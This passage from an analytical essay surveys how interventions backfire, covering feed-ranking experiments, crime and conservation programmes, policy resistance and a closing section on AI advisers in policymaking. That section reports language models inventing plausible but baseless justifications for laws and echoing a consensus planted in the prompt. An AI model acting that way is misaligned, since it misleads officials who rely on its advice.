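An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, supports this objection. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

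Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from the rest, which could explain part of the asymmetry. The algorithm did not make people more hostile to the other party, whether the researchers switched it on or off.

Changing which posts a feed favours can reduce that hostility a little. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An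 earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a 2.1-point reduction.

These effects are small, but US polarisation on this scale has been rising by only about 0.6 points a year. People with the alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, while time on X rose by 0.32. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed them the ordinary feeds.

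*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which combining personalised rankings with a reward for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

The clearest example of a feed change backfiring comes from a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In 2022, it tried to reduce late-night use by promoting videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 randomly chosen users whose feeds promoted these reminders with 100,000 whose feeds did not. Promoting the reminders increased use between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%.

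The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think the algorithm had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and learned to show them more when they watched the reminders. The effect is surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the treated users received a reminder and the platform promoted at most one to each. But the users were randomly assigned, so this case has a much better counterfactual than Facebook's.

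### A change in what everyone posts

An experiment on individual users can measure how ranking affects them while everyone else's posts stay the same, but it misses the effect on users when a new ranking changes what others post. Suppose a user sees ten posts a week from the Polish party, of which five would have been negative before 2018. Once the party has adapted to the new ranking, a chronological feed might show eight negative posts and an engagement-ranked feed nine. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find a difference of one negative post, although the new ranking had added four.

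More formally, let a user's outcome be

Y = aR + bS

where R is 1 if the user has the new ranking and 0 otherwise, and S measures how negative the available posts are. Both groups in the experiment face the same S, so the difference between them is a. Giving everyone the new ranking has an effect of a + bΔS, where ΔS is the change in what people post. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a but no information about bΔS. Measuring both would require randomising whole networks of people together with those who write for them.

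Randomising creators instead of readers does not solve the problem, because creators compete for the same places in the feed. As *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains, raising some creators' scores pushes other creators' posts down. The difference between the two groups of creators is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of changing every creator's score.

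Effects that pass between users can be large. In an earlier experiment, Facebook told users which of their friends had voted. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through those users' friends. For this reason, they expect experiments on individuals to underestimate most effects of social media. That justifies giving null results less weight, but it doesn't show that the hidden effect is large or harmful.

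Some evidence suggests that Facebook's pages and groups posted a larger share of political content after the change than they would have without it. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected 193 million posts from pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They used the trend before January 2018 to predict the political share of posts without the change. The actual share was 15.5% higher than predicted in the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so a predicted share of 18% would become about 21% in the first year.

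The number of political posts hardly changed, however. If their share rose by 15.5% while their number stayed level, the total number of posts must have been about 13% below the prediction. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the algorithm filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data cover what pages and groups published, not what the feed displayed. A more natural reading is that publishers of non-political material posted less because fewer people saw it. The prediction is also uncertain because the four years included two national elections and the covid pandemic.

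The 2018 change probably made political material on Facebook angrier and more prominent. It is much less certain that the change backfired in the strict sense of reducing well-being, which Facebook said it aimed to improve. The experiments on X and on alternative feeds found no effect on well-being, but neither tested the 2018 formula.

Facebook began to demote political and civic content in early 2021, which reduced the reward for posting it, but the earlier mix of posts did not return. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that people saw less news. Yet Zaman and colleagues estimate that the number of political posts from pages and groups fell by only about half a percent, and their share did not measurably change.

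## What predicted the failures, and how often interventions backfire

The cases of sparrows, vaccines, wells and news feeds were chosen because something went wrong, or seemed to, so they cannot show what causes failure. In most of them, the harm took a year or more to appear. But many successful measures also take years to show benefits, and few people write case studies about them. A delay is a warning sign only if it is more common among failures than among successes. How often interventions backfire also matters, because if backfires are rare, even a real warning sign will produce mostly false alarms.

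### Harm in social programmes

The most direct count of how often interventions backfire comes from crime prevention. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) examined 15 systematic reviews covering 574 studies of programmes for individuals, from parent training to boot camps. Each study compared people in a programme with a control group. Of 645 measured effects on crime, 232 (36%) were beneficial, 391 (61%) were too small to distinguish from zero, and 22 (3.4%) were harmful.

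Chance alone would produce some of these harmful results. Under the usual standard of statistical significance, a programme with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing harmful. If all the null results came from programmes with no effect, about ten of the 22 could be flukes. Only three of the 22 came from randomised experiments, and ten of the studies also found good or neutral effects on other outcomes.

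But the count also misses real harm, because a small study can easily fail to detect it. Scared Straight was an American programme that took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Two of its seven studies found statistically significant harm, and the other five counted as null even though their results all leaned towards harm. A review that pooled all seven found that the programme increased crime.

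Looking only at the 22 harmful results can also mislead. Four of them came from programmes for juveniles that could have been run in groups or one to one, and all four used groups. They seem to confirm a popular theory that delinquents in a group teach each other bad behaviour, but many of the effective programmes for juveniles use groups too. Welsh and Rocque think the theory explains at most some of the harm. They attribute the harm from Scared Straight to a bad idea. They suspect that the five harmful drug courts (out of 154 studies) carried out a good idea badly, because drug courts reduced reoffending by 12% on average, but the original studies contained too little detail about how the courts worked to confirm this.

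Randomised trials show a similar pattern. *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) discusses a survey of 122 criminal justice trials over fifty years. Only 29 found a significant benefit, and in 45 (37%) the estimated effect was not in the desired direction. If no programme had any effect, chance alone would produce that result in about half the trials, so the 37% mostly reflects how little the programmes achieved rather than harm they caused.

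Results in schools are similar. Between 2010 and 2016, the US Department of Education spent $1.4 billion on 172 grants, mostly to improve teaching or turn around weak schools. Its research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, reported in 2024 that only 26% of the evaluations found at least one benefit and no harm to students' results. According to The Hechinger Report's *Only a quarter of federally funded education innovations benefited students*, the most common finding in the 112 sound evaluations was no effect, and a "small handful" of projects left students worse off.

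One of those projects shows how much a verdict can depend on when evaluators measure the results. Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme for struggling six- and seven-year-olds, produced a large gain in the first year. Three years later, a follow-up study found that the tutored children read far worse than similar children who were not tutored. The organisation behind the programme disputes the finding because the follow-up had data on only a quarter of the original participants.

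Broader estimates are consistent with this but less precise. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work?* traces one widely quoted figure to David Anderson, then at the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy. He wrote in 2008 that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated programmes had small or no effects, and that some had negative ones. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* describes a review of ten trials of large US federal programmes, nine of which found weak or no benefits.

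In international development, even a good average result in past studies is a poor guide to how the next programme will do. Mother Jones' *Most Studies of Social Interventions Are Pretty Worthless* (2018) reports an analysis by the economist Eva Vivalt, in which a typical result differed from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. If earlier studies of a school programme found an average gain of 0.5 standard deviations, the next result is as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 1 as inside it. If results fall above and below the average equally often, the chance of a negative result is about one in four. Some negative results would be noise, so the chance of real harm is lower.

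### Harm in conservation

Removing rats, goats, cats and other invasive mammals from islands has a good record. *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains* (Jones, Holmes and colleagues, 2016) found that 236 native animal species had benefited on 181 islands. Seven species on six islands had suffered losses and not recovered after 3 to 17 years.

The true balance is probably less one-sided. The researchers counted effects on native animals but not on plants, so their count would have left out the damage that rabbits did to Macquarie Island's vegetation. They also note that few studies look at effects on the whole ecosystem. But they expect that they missed many benefits too, because monitoring after eradications is so patchy.

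Biological control of weeds is a harder test because it means releasing a foreign organism, usually an insect that eats the weed in its native range, and the release can't be reversed. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) found that four of 512 released species (0.8%) had reduced populations of other plants. The worst was a moth introduced to the Caribbean to eat cacti. It later reached Florida, where it threatens a rare native cactus.

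*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) gives a much higher figure, 13.1% (60 of 457 species), because it counts any recorded attack on native or useful plants. Most of those attacks were brief, or stopped when the weed declined. Roughly, the lower figure measures backfires and the higher one measures side effects. EPPO, the European and Mediterranean plant protection body, summarises a study of the benefits, in which 65.7% of the targeted weeds came under some degree of control.

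These rates can't be meaningfully averaged, because one counts effects, another counts species and another counts released insects. But in each field that has a count, serious harm is uncommon, at about 4% or less. Social programmes have no detectable effect far more often than they do harm.

None of these counts covers measures like the polio vaccine switch or the conflict minerals law, which changed conditions for whole populations at once. Researchers can rarely run trials of such measures, and Stevenson points out that nobody can pilot a systemic reform before scaling it up. Ethical rules also keep interventions that look dangerous out of trials. How often system-wide interventions backfire is unknown, and the rate could be well above 4%.

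### "It will only make things worse"

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that people predict backfires far more often than they happen. He studied two centuries of arguments against reform and found that opponents of the French Revolution, wider voting rights and poor relief had all claimed that the change would worsen what it was meant to improve. Hirschman called this the perversity thesis. It appeals to critics because it lets them share the reformer's goal, reject the reform and seem cleverer than the reformer.

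Hirschman accepted that some reforms backfire, but he argued that unintended effects are often welcome and that harmful ones usually cancel only part of the benefit. He also noticed that critics often combine the perversity thesis with the claim that reform changes nothing, which he called the futility thesis. If society is so stable that reforms have no effect, it is hard to see how they could also do great harm.

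The trials support him on this, because their many null results are evidence for futility and therefore against perversity. Policing offers a more specific test. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examines 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places, including policing, and concludes that these measures do not displace much crime to nearby areas. This counts against the common objection that concentrating police on a few dangerous streets will just move crime elsewhere.

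A warning can itself do harm if people believe it for too long, as happened with the 80% rule for rubella vaccine. The mechanism behind the rule was real, but most of the countries that delayed the vaccine because of it did not meet the conditions under which the mechanism operates.

However, a clichéd argument can still be right in a particular case. Zhu Xi's objection to killing sparrows fits Hirschman's pattern well, and Zhu was right. The better warnings are specific enough to check. In 1983, Roy Anderson and Robert May said that rubella vaccination in England would backfire below about 55% coverage, and explained why. A critic who cannot name a mechanism or say when it would operate has given little reason to stop an intervention.

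### When a system pushes back

John Sterman, who studies complex systems at MIT, uses the term policy resistance for a system's tendency to respond to an intervention in ways that defeat it. For instance, when planners build a road to relieve congestion, the faster journeys attract more drivers. Sterman argues that such results are simply effects, and that people call them side effects because their understanding of the system didn't include them.

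The idea can be put in a simple formula. Let D be the benefit an intervention would have if nothing else changed, and let c be the share of it that the response cancels. Then

net benefit = D(1 − c)

If c is 0, the plan works as designed. If c is between 0 and 1, some of the benefit survives, and if c is 1, there is no net change. The intervention backfires only if c is more than 1, meaning the response is larger than the effect that provoked it.

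In the simple rubella model used earlier, c varies with R₀ even for the same vaccine at the same coverage. Suppose that half of all children become immune and everyone else's risk stays the same. The share of people infected between the ages of 15 and 45 would then halve, from 10.4% to 5.2% when R₀ is 10. In the model it rises to 15.9%, so c is about 2. When R₀ is 6, the response cancels about half the expected benefit. When R₀ is 3, c is about −0.5, because slower spread protects unvaccinated people too. Planners who ignored the response would therefore overestimate the benefit when R₀ is 10 or 6 and underestimate it when R₀ is 3.

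Stevenson offers a related explanation for the many null results in criminal justice. She argues that "stabilizing forces" push people back towards the path they were already on, and that small interventions rarely cascade into large and lasting changes. These forces do not normally push people beyond their old path, which may be why programmes so often achieve nothing and so seldom do harm. In several of the backfires, by contrast, the response could grow by itself. Insects and rabbits bred, and outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio led to vaccination campaigns that started new outbreaks.

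*Unintended Feedbacks* (Larrosa, Carrasco and Milner-Gulland, 2016) sorts such responses by how the intervention affects the connections in a system. Its typology is meant for people's reactions to conservation projects, but it also works for most of the cases here.

A flow feedback occurs when an intervention strengthens or weakens an existing loop. For example, publishers had always posted what drew a reaction, and Facebook's new weights rewarded them more for doing so. A deletion feedback occurs when an intervention removes somebody or something from the system, as with the sparrows and the cats. The boycott of Congolese minerals also did this by removing the buyers who had given armed groups a reason to tax mines rather than loot villages. An addition feedback occurs when an intervention creates a new participant or connection. Hanoi's bounty created a market for rat tails, which led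 people to farm rats.

Deletions are the easiest to check in advance, because planners know what they are about to remove and can ask what else it does. Additions are harder to check because they depend on what people will invent. The typology helps organise a search but does not predict how large a response will be. Larrosa and colleagues consider the existing evidence too anecdotal to guide decisions, and show that common planning tools could give misleading advice if they ignore these feedbacks.

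### The cases side by side

The table compares the nine interventions whose harm researchers have estimated relative to a counterfactual. Bangladesh has two rows, one for the original wells and one for the advice to abandon the contaminated ones. The bounties at Fort Benning and in Hanoi are missing because nobody made such an estimate for them. It remains doubtful whether the interventions involving the cats, the badgers and Facebook backfired in the strict sense.

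| Case | Response planners left out or underrated | Time before harm showed | Partial coverage | Full scale at once | Proxy target | Reversible | Harm predicted before it showed | Did bad news reach those in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's sparrows | Insects multiplied | About a year | No | Yes | Yes, birds killed | Mostly, by 1965 | Yes, from the birds' diet and Prussian history | Late, with false harvest figures |
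| Macquarie Island's cats | Rabbits multiplied | A few years | No | Yes | No | Yes, for about A$20 million | Yes, in one sentence of the 1996 plan | Yes, but baiting took ten years |
| Badger culling | Survivors ranged further | Up to five years | Yes | No | No | Yes, the harm faded | Unclear; the trial was meant to find out | Yes, through the trial |
| Rubella vaccine in Greece | Unvaccinated people caught it later | About 18 years | Yes | No | No | Yes, with higher coverage | Yes, from epidemic models | Poorly, for lack of surveillance |
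| Polio vaccine switch | Weak campaigns started new outbreaks | Two to four years | Yes | Yes | Partly, national immunity estimates | Barely, as production had ended | Yes, from models and northern Nigeria | Yes, but with no planned review |
| Tube wells | None; the arsenic was already there | Ten years or more | No | No | Yes, having a well | Slowly | No | Late |
| Leaving red wells | Families used dirtier or more distant water | About ten years | Yes, too few deep wells | Nearly | Yes, arsenic alone | Yes | Yes, from disease rates | Unclear |
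| Conflict minerals law | Armed groups looted or fought over gold | Months | Yes, gold escaped | Yes | Yes, armed groups' income | Only in part | No known warning | Yes, through regular audits |
| Facebook's 2018 feed | Publishers and parties posted more divisive material | Months | No | Yes | Yes, comments and shares | Only in part | No known warning | Yes, but managers protected the proxy |

Planners left out or underrated a response by the system in every row but one. The exception is the original wells in Bangladesh, where nothing in the system reacted. So policy resistance does not explain every backfire, and looking for feedback loops would not have helped there in the 1970s.

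Partial coverage was a problem in five cases. In the badger trial and the two vaccine cases, the harm fell mainly on places or people the intervention had missed. Six of the nine interventions started at or near full scale. Five targeted a proxy, and the polio planners partly relied on one.

These counts say little without a comparison. Let b be the base rate of backfires, f the share of backfires that have some property, and s the share of all other interventions that have it. The chance that an intervention with the property will backfire is

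fb ÷ (fb + s(1 − b))

For full-scale launches, f is 6 out of 9, and we can use the 3.4% from crime prevention for b. If only a tenth of other interventions start at full scale, a full-scale launch has a 19% chance of backfiring, which is a serious warning. If half do, the chance is 4.5%, barely above the base rate. Nobody has measured s for government policy in general, and nine hand-picked cases give only a rough estimate of f.

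The limited evidence suggests that most of these properties are also common among successes. An eradication has to cover a whole island at once, because any animals left alive will breed. Releasing insects to control weeds is about as irreversible as an intervention can be, yet fewer than 1% of the insects released have reduced populations of other plants. Vaccination campaigns nearly always miss some children, but partial coverage usually still helps. Proxies are just as hard to avoid, since schools have to judge teaching by something like test scores.

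A neglected response, partial coverage or a bad proxy can cause harm, while a full-scale launch, a long delay and having no way to reverse the intervention mostly affect how much harm accumulates before anyone can stop it. The polio switch combined the last three properties, unlike the badger trial, which ran in a limited number of areas with comparison sites. Both may have triggered a harmful response, but the government could suspend reactive culling once the interim results came in.

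This distinction matters because one kind of property is easier to see beforehand than the other. Someone had to understand the island to know that rabbits would multiply. No one needed a forecast to know that 155 countries would switch vaccines within two weeks, that manufacturers would stop making the old one, or that GPEI had no date for a review, because planners can usually find such facts in their own plans.

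### Missing from the model, or wrong in it

The cases differ most in why planners failed to prevent the harm. In some, nobody had considered it. Standard tests for drinking water did not include arsenic, and there is no sign that Congress expected a reporting rule to make armed groups loot more villages. In others, planners had considered the danger but assumed that something would contain it. The modellers of the polio switch counted on aggressive responses to outbreaks, and the managers of Macquarie Island counted on a virus whose supply then ran out.

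Weed control is the one field where researchers have counted how many failures were predictable. Hinz and colleagues identified 132 distinct cases in which a species released to control a weed attacked other plants. They judged that 70 of these (53%) were predictable from what people knew before the release. In 58 of the other 62 cases, nobody had tested the plant that was attacked. In the remaining four, scientists had tested the plant and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

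When a prediction failed, the cause was nearly always a gap in the testing rather than a wrong test result. The exact share is uncertain, because where records were unclear and there was no comparable case, Hinz and colleagues assumed that nobody had tested the plant. The finding also may not apply to societies. An insect's taste in plants is fairly stable, so a test in a cage usually gives the right answer, but there is no equivalent test for whether 155 governments will run good vaccination campaigns.

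The 70 predictable cases show that lack of knowledge is not always the problem. When Canadian and American officials released a European weevil to control invasive thistles in the 1960s, they had to show that it was safe for crops but did not have to show that it was safe for native plants. Suckling and Sforza explain that people then valued rangeland far more than wild thistles. The officials tested the weevil on one native thistle, and it later attacked several. Better science would have made little difference while people cared so little about harm to native thistles.

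More precise modelling cannot reveal a harm that is not in the model. To find such harms, planners need to consult people with different knowledge and measure things they do not expect to change. When the danger is already in the model, they need to ask how likely the model's assumptions are to hold and what happens if those assumptions are wrong.

Testing more widely has reduced harm in weed control. The share of releases that led to attacks on other plants fell from 14.8% before 1961 to 5.3% between 1991 and 2008, and the share of species causing lasting attacks fell from 12% to 1%. Stricter rules may account for some of this, but they can also keep out useful species. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues reviewed five species that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States and concluded that regulators would probably reject all five today,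 although tests before release had either predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it.

### What people could have known

Knowing how an intervention turned out can make the failures in the table seem more predictable than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, known as hindsight bias, in 1975. He had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them how the war had ended, but gave different groups different endings. People rated an outcome as more likely if he had told them it was the true one, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. People are mostly unaware of this bias.

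The bias affects researchers too. Hinz and colleagues knew which plants the insects had attacked when they judged whether people could have predicted the attacks, so their 53% may be too high. Any claim that a property in the table "should have" alerted someone is subject to the same bias.

Warnings written before the harm occurred are better evidence, because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Someone gave such a warning in five of the nine cases, but only Zhu Xi and the Tasmanian parks service clearly did so before the intervention began. The first models of the rubella problem came several years after the vaccine went on sale in Greece. The estimate that leaving shallow wells would increase diarrhoea appeared in 2003, four years into the testing campaign, when a warning could only have limited the damage.

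The warnings that came true also need to be compared with those that did not, such as the Bangladeshi government's fear of arsenic in deep wells. A critic who objects to every reform will sometimes be right, and people will remember those times. Anyone testing whether a forecaster can foresee backfires therefore has to include interventions that worked or did nothing, and count the false alarms.

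### Why bad news travels badly

In most of the nine cases, somebody in charge eventually heard about the harm, but this seldom led to quick action. Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies*, discussed the reasons with 14 British policymakers, researchers and evaluators at a one-day workshop. The participants thought that governments demand stronger evidence of harm than of success. Politicians are under pressure not to admit to a U-turn, and a costly or prominent policy is hard to change once begun. Some ministers change course quietly while insisting in public that the policy continues.

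*Evaluating unintended consequences* (Oliver, Lorenc and Tinkler, 2019), a second paper from the same workshop, describes a more practical obstacle, which is that most areas of policy have no regulator or reporting system for harm. Drug researchers, by contrast, have to report adverse effects. Policy evaluators usually have to decide in advance which unintended effect to measure, and their choice can look arbitrary or hostile in a way that measuring the official goal does not. They may also learn to play down unwelcome findings if they depend on the officials responsible for the policy for future work.

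Some participants thought that more testing and better consultation would reveal many harms in advance. Others called this an "illusion of control" and preferred to focus on responding well to harms. Only 14 of the 44 people the researchers approached took part, too few to settle the disagreement, and the workshop collected opinions rather than measuring what governments do. But the cases fit much of what the participants said. GPEI's leaders took years to accept that the polio switch was failing, and Facebook judged repairs to its feed by their effect on the faulty measure. The badger trial did better because its scientists had decided beforehand to count infected herds both inside and outside the culled areas, so nobody had to argue later for checking.

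## How well AI advisers foresee policy effects

An AI adviser is trained on far more text than any official could read, so it might identify a danger that planners have overlooked, as the promoters of Bangladesh's tube wells overlooked arsenic. So far, governments seem to use such advisers mostly to draft and sort documents. The evidence on whether AI advisers can foresee a policy's effects is limited and mixed.

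### Drafting rules in Washington and Kingsland

US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Some help to make regulations. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before issuing the final version. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments (Lee, 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*).

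The Department of Transportation also plans to draft the rules themselves with a version of Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes ProPublica reviewed, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough" and said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. At an earlier demonstration, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. Some staff objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject and existing law, and that mistakes could get people injured or killed. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers, leaving fewer people to catch mistakes.

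The most detailed record of an official using an AI adviser comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. The reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for their chatbot transcripts, and Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent him all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes what Hsieh found. In December 2025 Spell told ChatGPT to rewrite another Georgia county's draft regulations on data centres for Kingsland, and he had a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 less than three months later, and one member praised whoever had drafted it.

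The council later rescinded the ordinance. It reportedly referred to a zoning district that Kingsland does not have, and the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*). Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance. But according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda, and nobody told the council that AI had written it.

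A wrong zoning district is a drafting error, not a failure of foresight, and anyone who knew the city's code could have found it. But a review that misses such an error is unlikely to anticipate something harder, such as how developers will respond to the fees.

### Better decisions or better justifications

Caputo argues that AI could improve agencies' decisions by making them easier to check. As government took on more technical problems, courts and Congress could no longer follow the reasoning, so they checked whether agencies had followed the right procedures, and those procedures multiplied. Changing one number in the US standard for fine particles in the air took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. AI could pick out the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and let judges, legislators and the public ask questions about a huge record with little effort. In return, Caputo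 wants agencies to document how they test and update their AI systems, and wants courts to defer only to agencies that have audited those systems properly.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel doubts that a shortage of information is what holds agencies back. In his view, officials mostly settle policy outside the public process, and the reasons they publish may not be their real ones. He expects that if their incentives stay the same, AI will give them better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

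Broughel also thinks AI could worsen the information that agencies get from public comments. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that its author had something at stake and knew the subject. If anyone can generate one with little effort, agencies may give all of them less weight, and people with real knowledge may stop writing. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake.

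In a reply, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks powerful AI could create some of those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly.

Some evidence suggests that AI is good at justifying laws. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models descriptions of 15 changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official explanation for each. An AI judge compared the results with the real explanations, and the three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. But for politically unusual proposals, the models invented plausible reasons that had no basis. Fifteen laws is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can write a convincing case for a law without any evidence that the law will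 work.

Past backfires suggest that Caputo and Broughel are each right about some cases. Mao overruled Zhu Xi's warning about the sparrows, and Facebook's managers rejected fixes that their own staff proposed, so a better adviser would probably have changed little. In Bangladesh, however, an adviser that suggested testing the wells for arsenic might have saved many lives. Advisers can help in cases like this only if they can foresee the problem.

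### Forty published findings

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four models on 40 published findings from economics and social science. One finding was that more parents picked up their children late after daycare centres began fining them for it. Each model answered a question about each finding ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in total. Fourteen questions asked for a yes or no. The other 26 asked whether the policy had led to an increase, a decrease or no significant change, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

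The models got 98.7% of the yes/no questions right, but this means little because the correct answer was "no" for at least 13 of the 14. A program that always answered "no" would have scored at least 93%. The models averaged 69.3% on the three-way questions, which were a better test.

| Model | Counter-intuitive three-way questions | All three-way questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
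| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% | 69.6% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% | 61.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2% | 51.7% | 67.6% |

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. On the three-way questions, a plain prompt gave 72% accuracy, and asking the model to think step by step about causes and confounding factors raised this to 93.1%. Telling the model it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 53.3%, mostly because it answered "no significant change" too often.

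Accuracy fell the most, to 34.2%, when the prompt included a fictitious consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect. That is about the same as guessing. This is a serious weakness in an adviser because officials seldom ask neutral questions. If they mention that their department expects no harm, the AI may repeat that view.

The paper's main claim is that models reason badly when a finding contradicts intuition. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the intuitive three-way questions but by only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. Averaged over all five prompts, however, accuracy was about the same on both, at 68.2% and 69%. GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on the counter-intuitive questions, so not all language models have this weakness. All four models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

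There were also only eight counter-intuitive three-way questions. The models did very badly on two of them, the daycare fines (39%) and US laws that let people carry concealed guns (38%). They averaged about 79% on the other six, above their average for the intuitive questions. Researchers still dispute the effect of the gun laws, as Yanjie He acknowledges, so some of the answers marked wrong may be right.

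It is unclear which findings are counter-intuitive. The author sorted them and asked three other people to check, but their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About two-thirds of the variation in accuracy lay between cases after the statistical model had adjusted for how intuitive each case was, so intuitiveness does not explain it. The paper nonetheless cites this variation as the reason for calling intuitiveness the "dominant factor".

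A more basic problem is that the answers were probably in the models' training data, because Yanjie He deliberately chose findings prominent enough to be there. The paper's argument against simple recall is that the models did no better on studies with more citations. This is weak evidence when all 40 studies are well known, so a high score may reflect memory rather than foresight.

Taking the majority of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. Asking an AI adviser the same question again is therefore a poor way to check its advice, and governments that rely on the same model may make the same errors.

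### Results that came out after training

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared AI forecasts with trial results that came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. The models based their forecasts on pre-registrations, the plans that economists file before they run a trial. The author sees "considerable scope for forecasts to inform policy and research". The paper also cites Ashokkumar and colleagues, who found in 2026 that AI can predict effects in social science experiments.

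*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) is less encouraging. It covers two field experiments, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, that had raised covid vaccination through interventions ranging from information to cash payments. The researchers tested models as released, models further trained on related trials and surveys, and models further trained on a small pilot of the experiment itself. None reproduced how the interventions had changed people's behaviour. Using the models to sharpen estimates from a small sample of people worked no better than using a simple four-item regression.

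The paper also warns that models may exaggerate the size of an effect even when they get the main result right. Whether a policy backfires can depend on that size. Suppose a policy prevents 50 illnesses and causes 70 others. An adviser that overestimated the benefit at 100 but estimated the harm correctly would recommend it.

Most direct comparisons between AI models and skilled human forecasters concern general events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used two quarters of a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site, to compare models with people who had a record of good predictions. It suggests that the leading models of the time could match the average user of such a site, a lower standard than the experts set. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested models on events that happened after their training and found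 that accuracy varied greatly with the subject and wording of the question.

Forecasting an event is also different from forecasting the effect of a policy. Someone might have correctly predicted that tuberculosis would fall in English cattle after the farmer-led badger culls began, without knowing whether the culls would contribute to the fall. In the notation used earlier, that prediction would concern only Y₁, the outcome with the policy, but a policy adviser has to estimate Y₁ − Y₀.

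*No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to this, using Weibo, a Chinese social network where users write fact-checking notes on posts. For five changes in Weibo's policy, the researchers used earlier data to estimate what activity would have been without the change. They then asked whether actual activity was more than 20% above the estimate, more than 20% below it, or within 20% of it, both in the first two weeks and from day 29 to day 90. Twelve people who knew the system answered the same 40 questions as the models, with the same materials. This makes the comparison between people and models fair, but the questions are not independent tests because they cover only five policy changes.

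### What a sound retrodiction test needs

The best-known backfires make poor test questions because a model can repeat the outcomes from its training data instead of predicting them. A model trained on accounts of China's campaign against sparrows can recall that insects multiplied afterward, and one trained on the story of Delhi's cobra bounty may repeat the claim that people bred cobras to collect it, for which there is no evidence. A sound test therefore needs outcomes that had not been published when the model's training ended.

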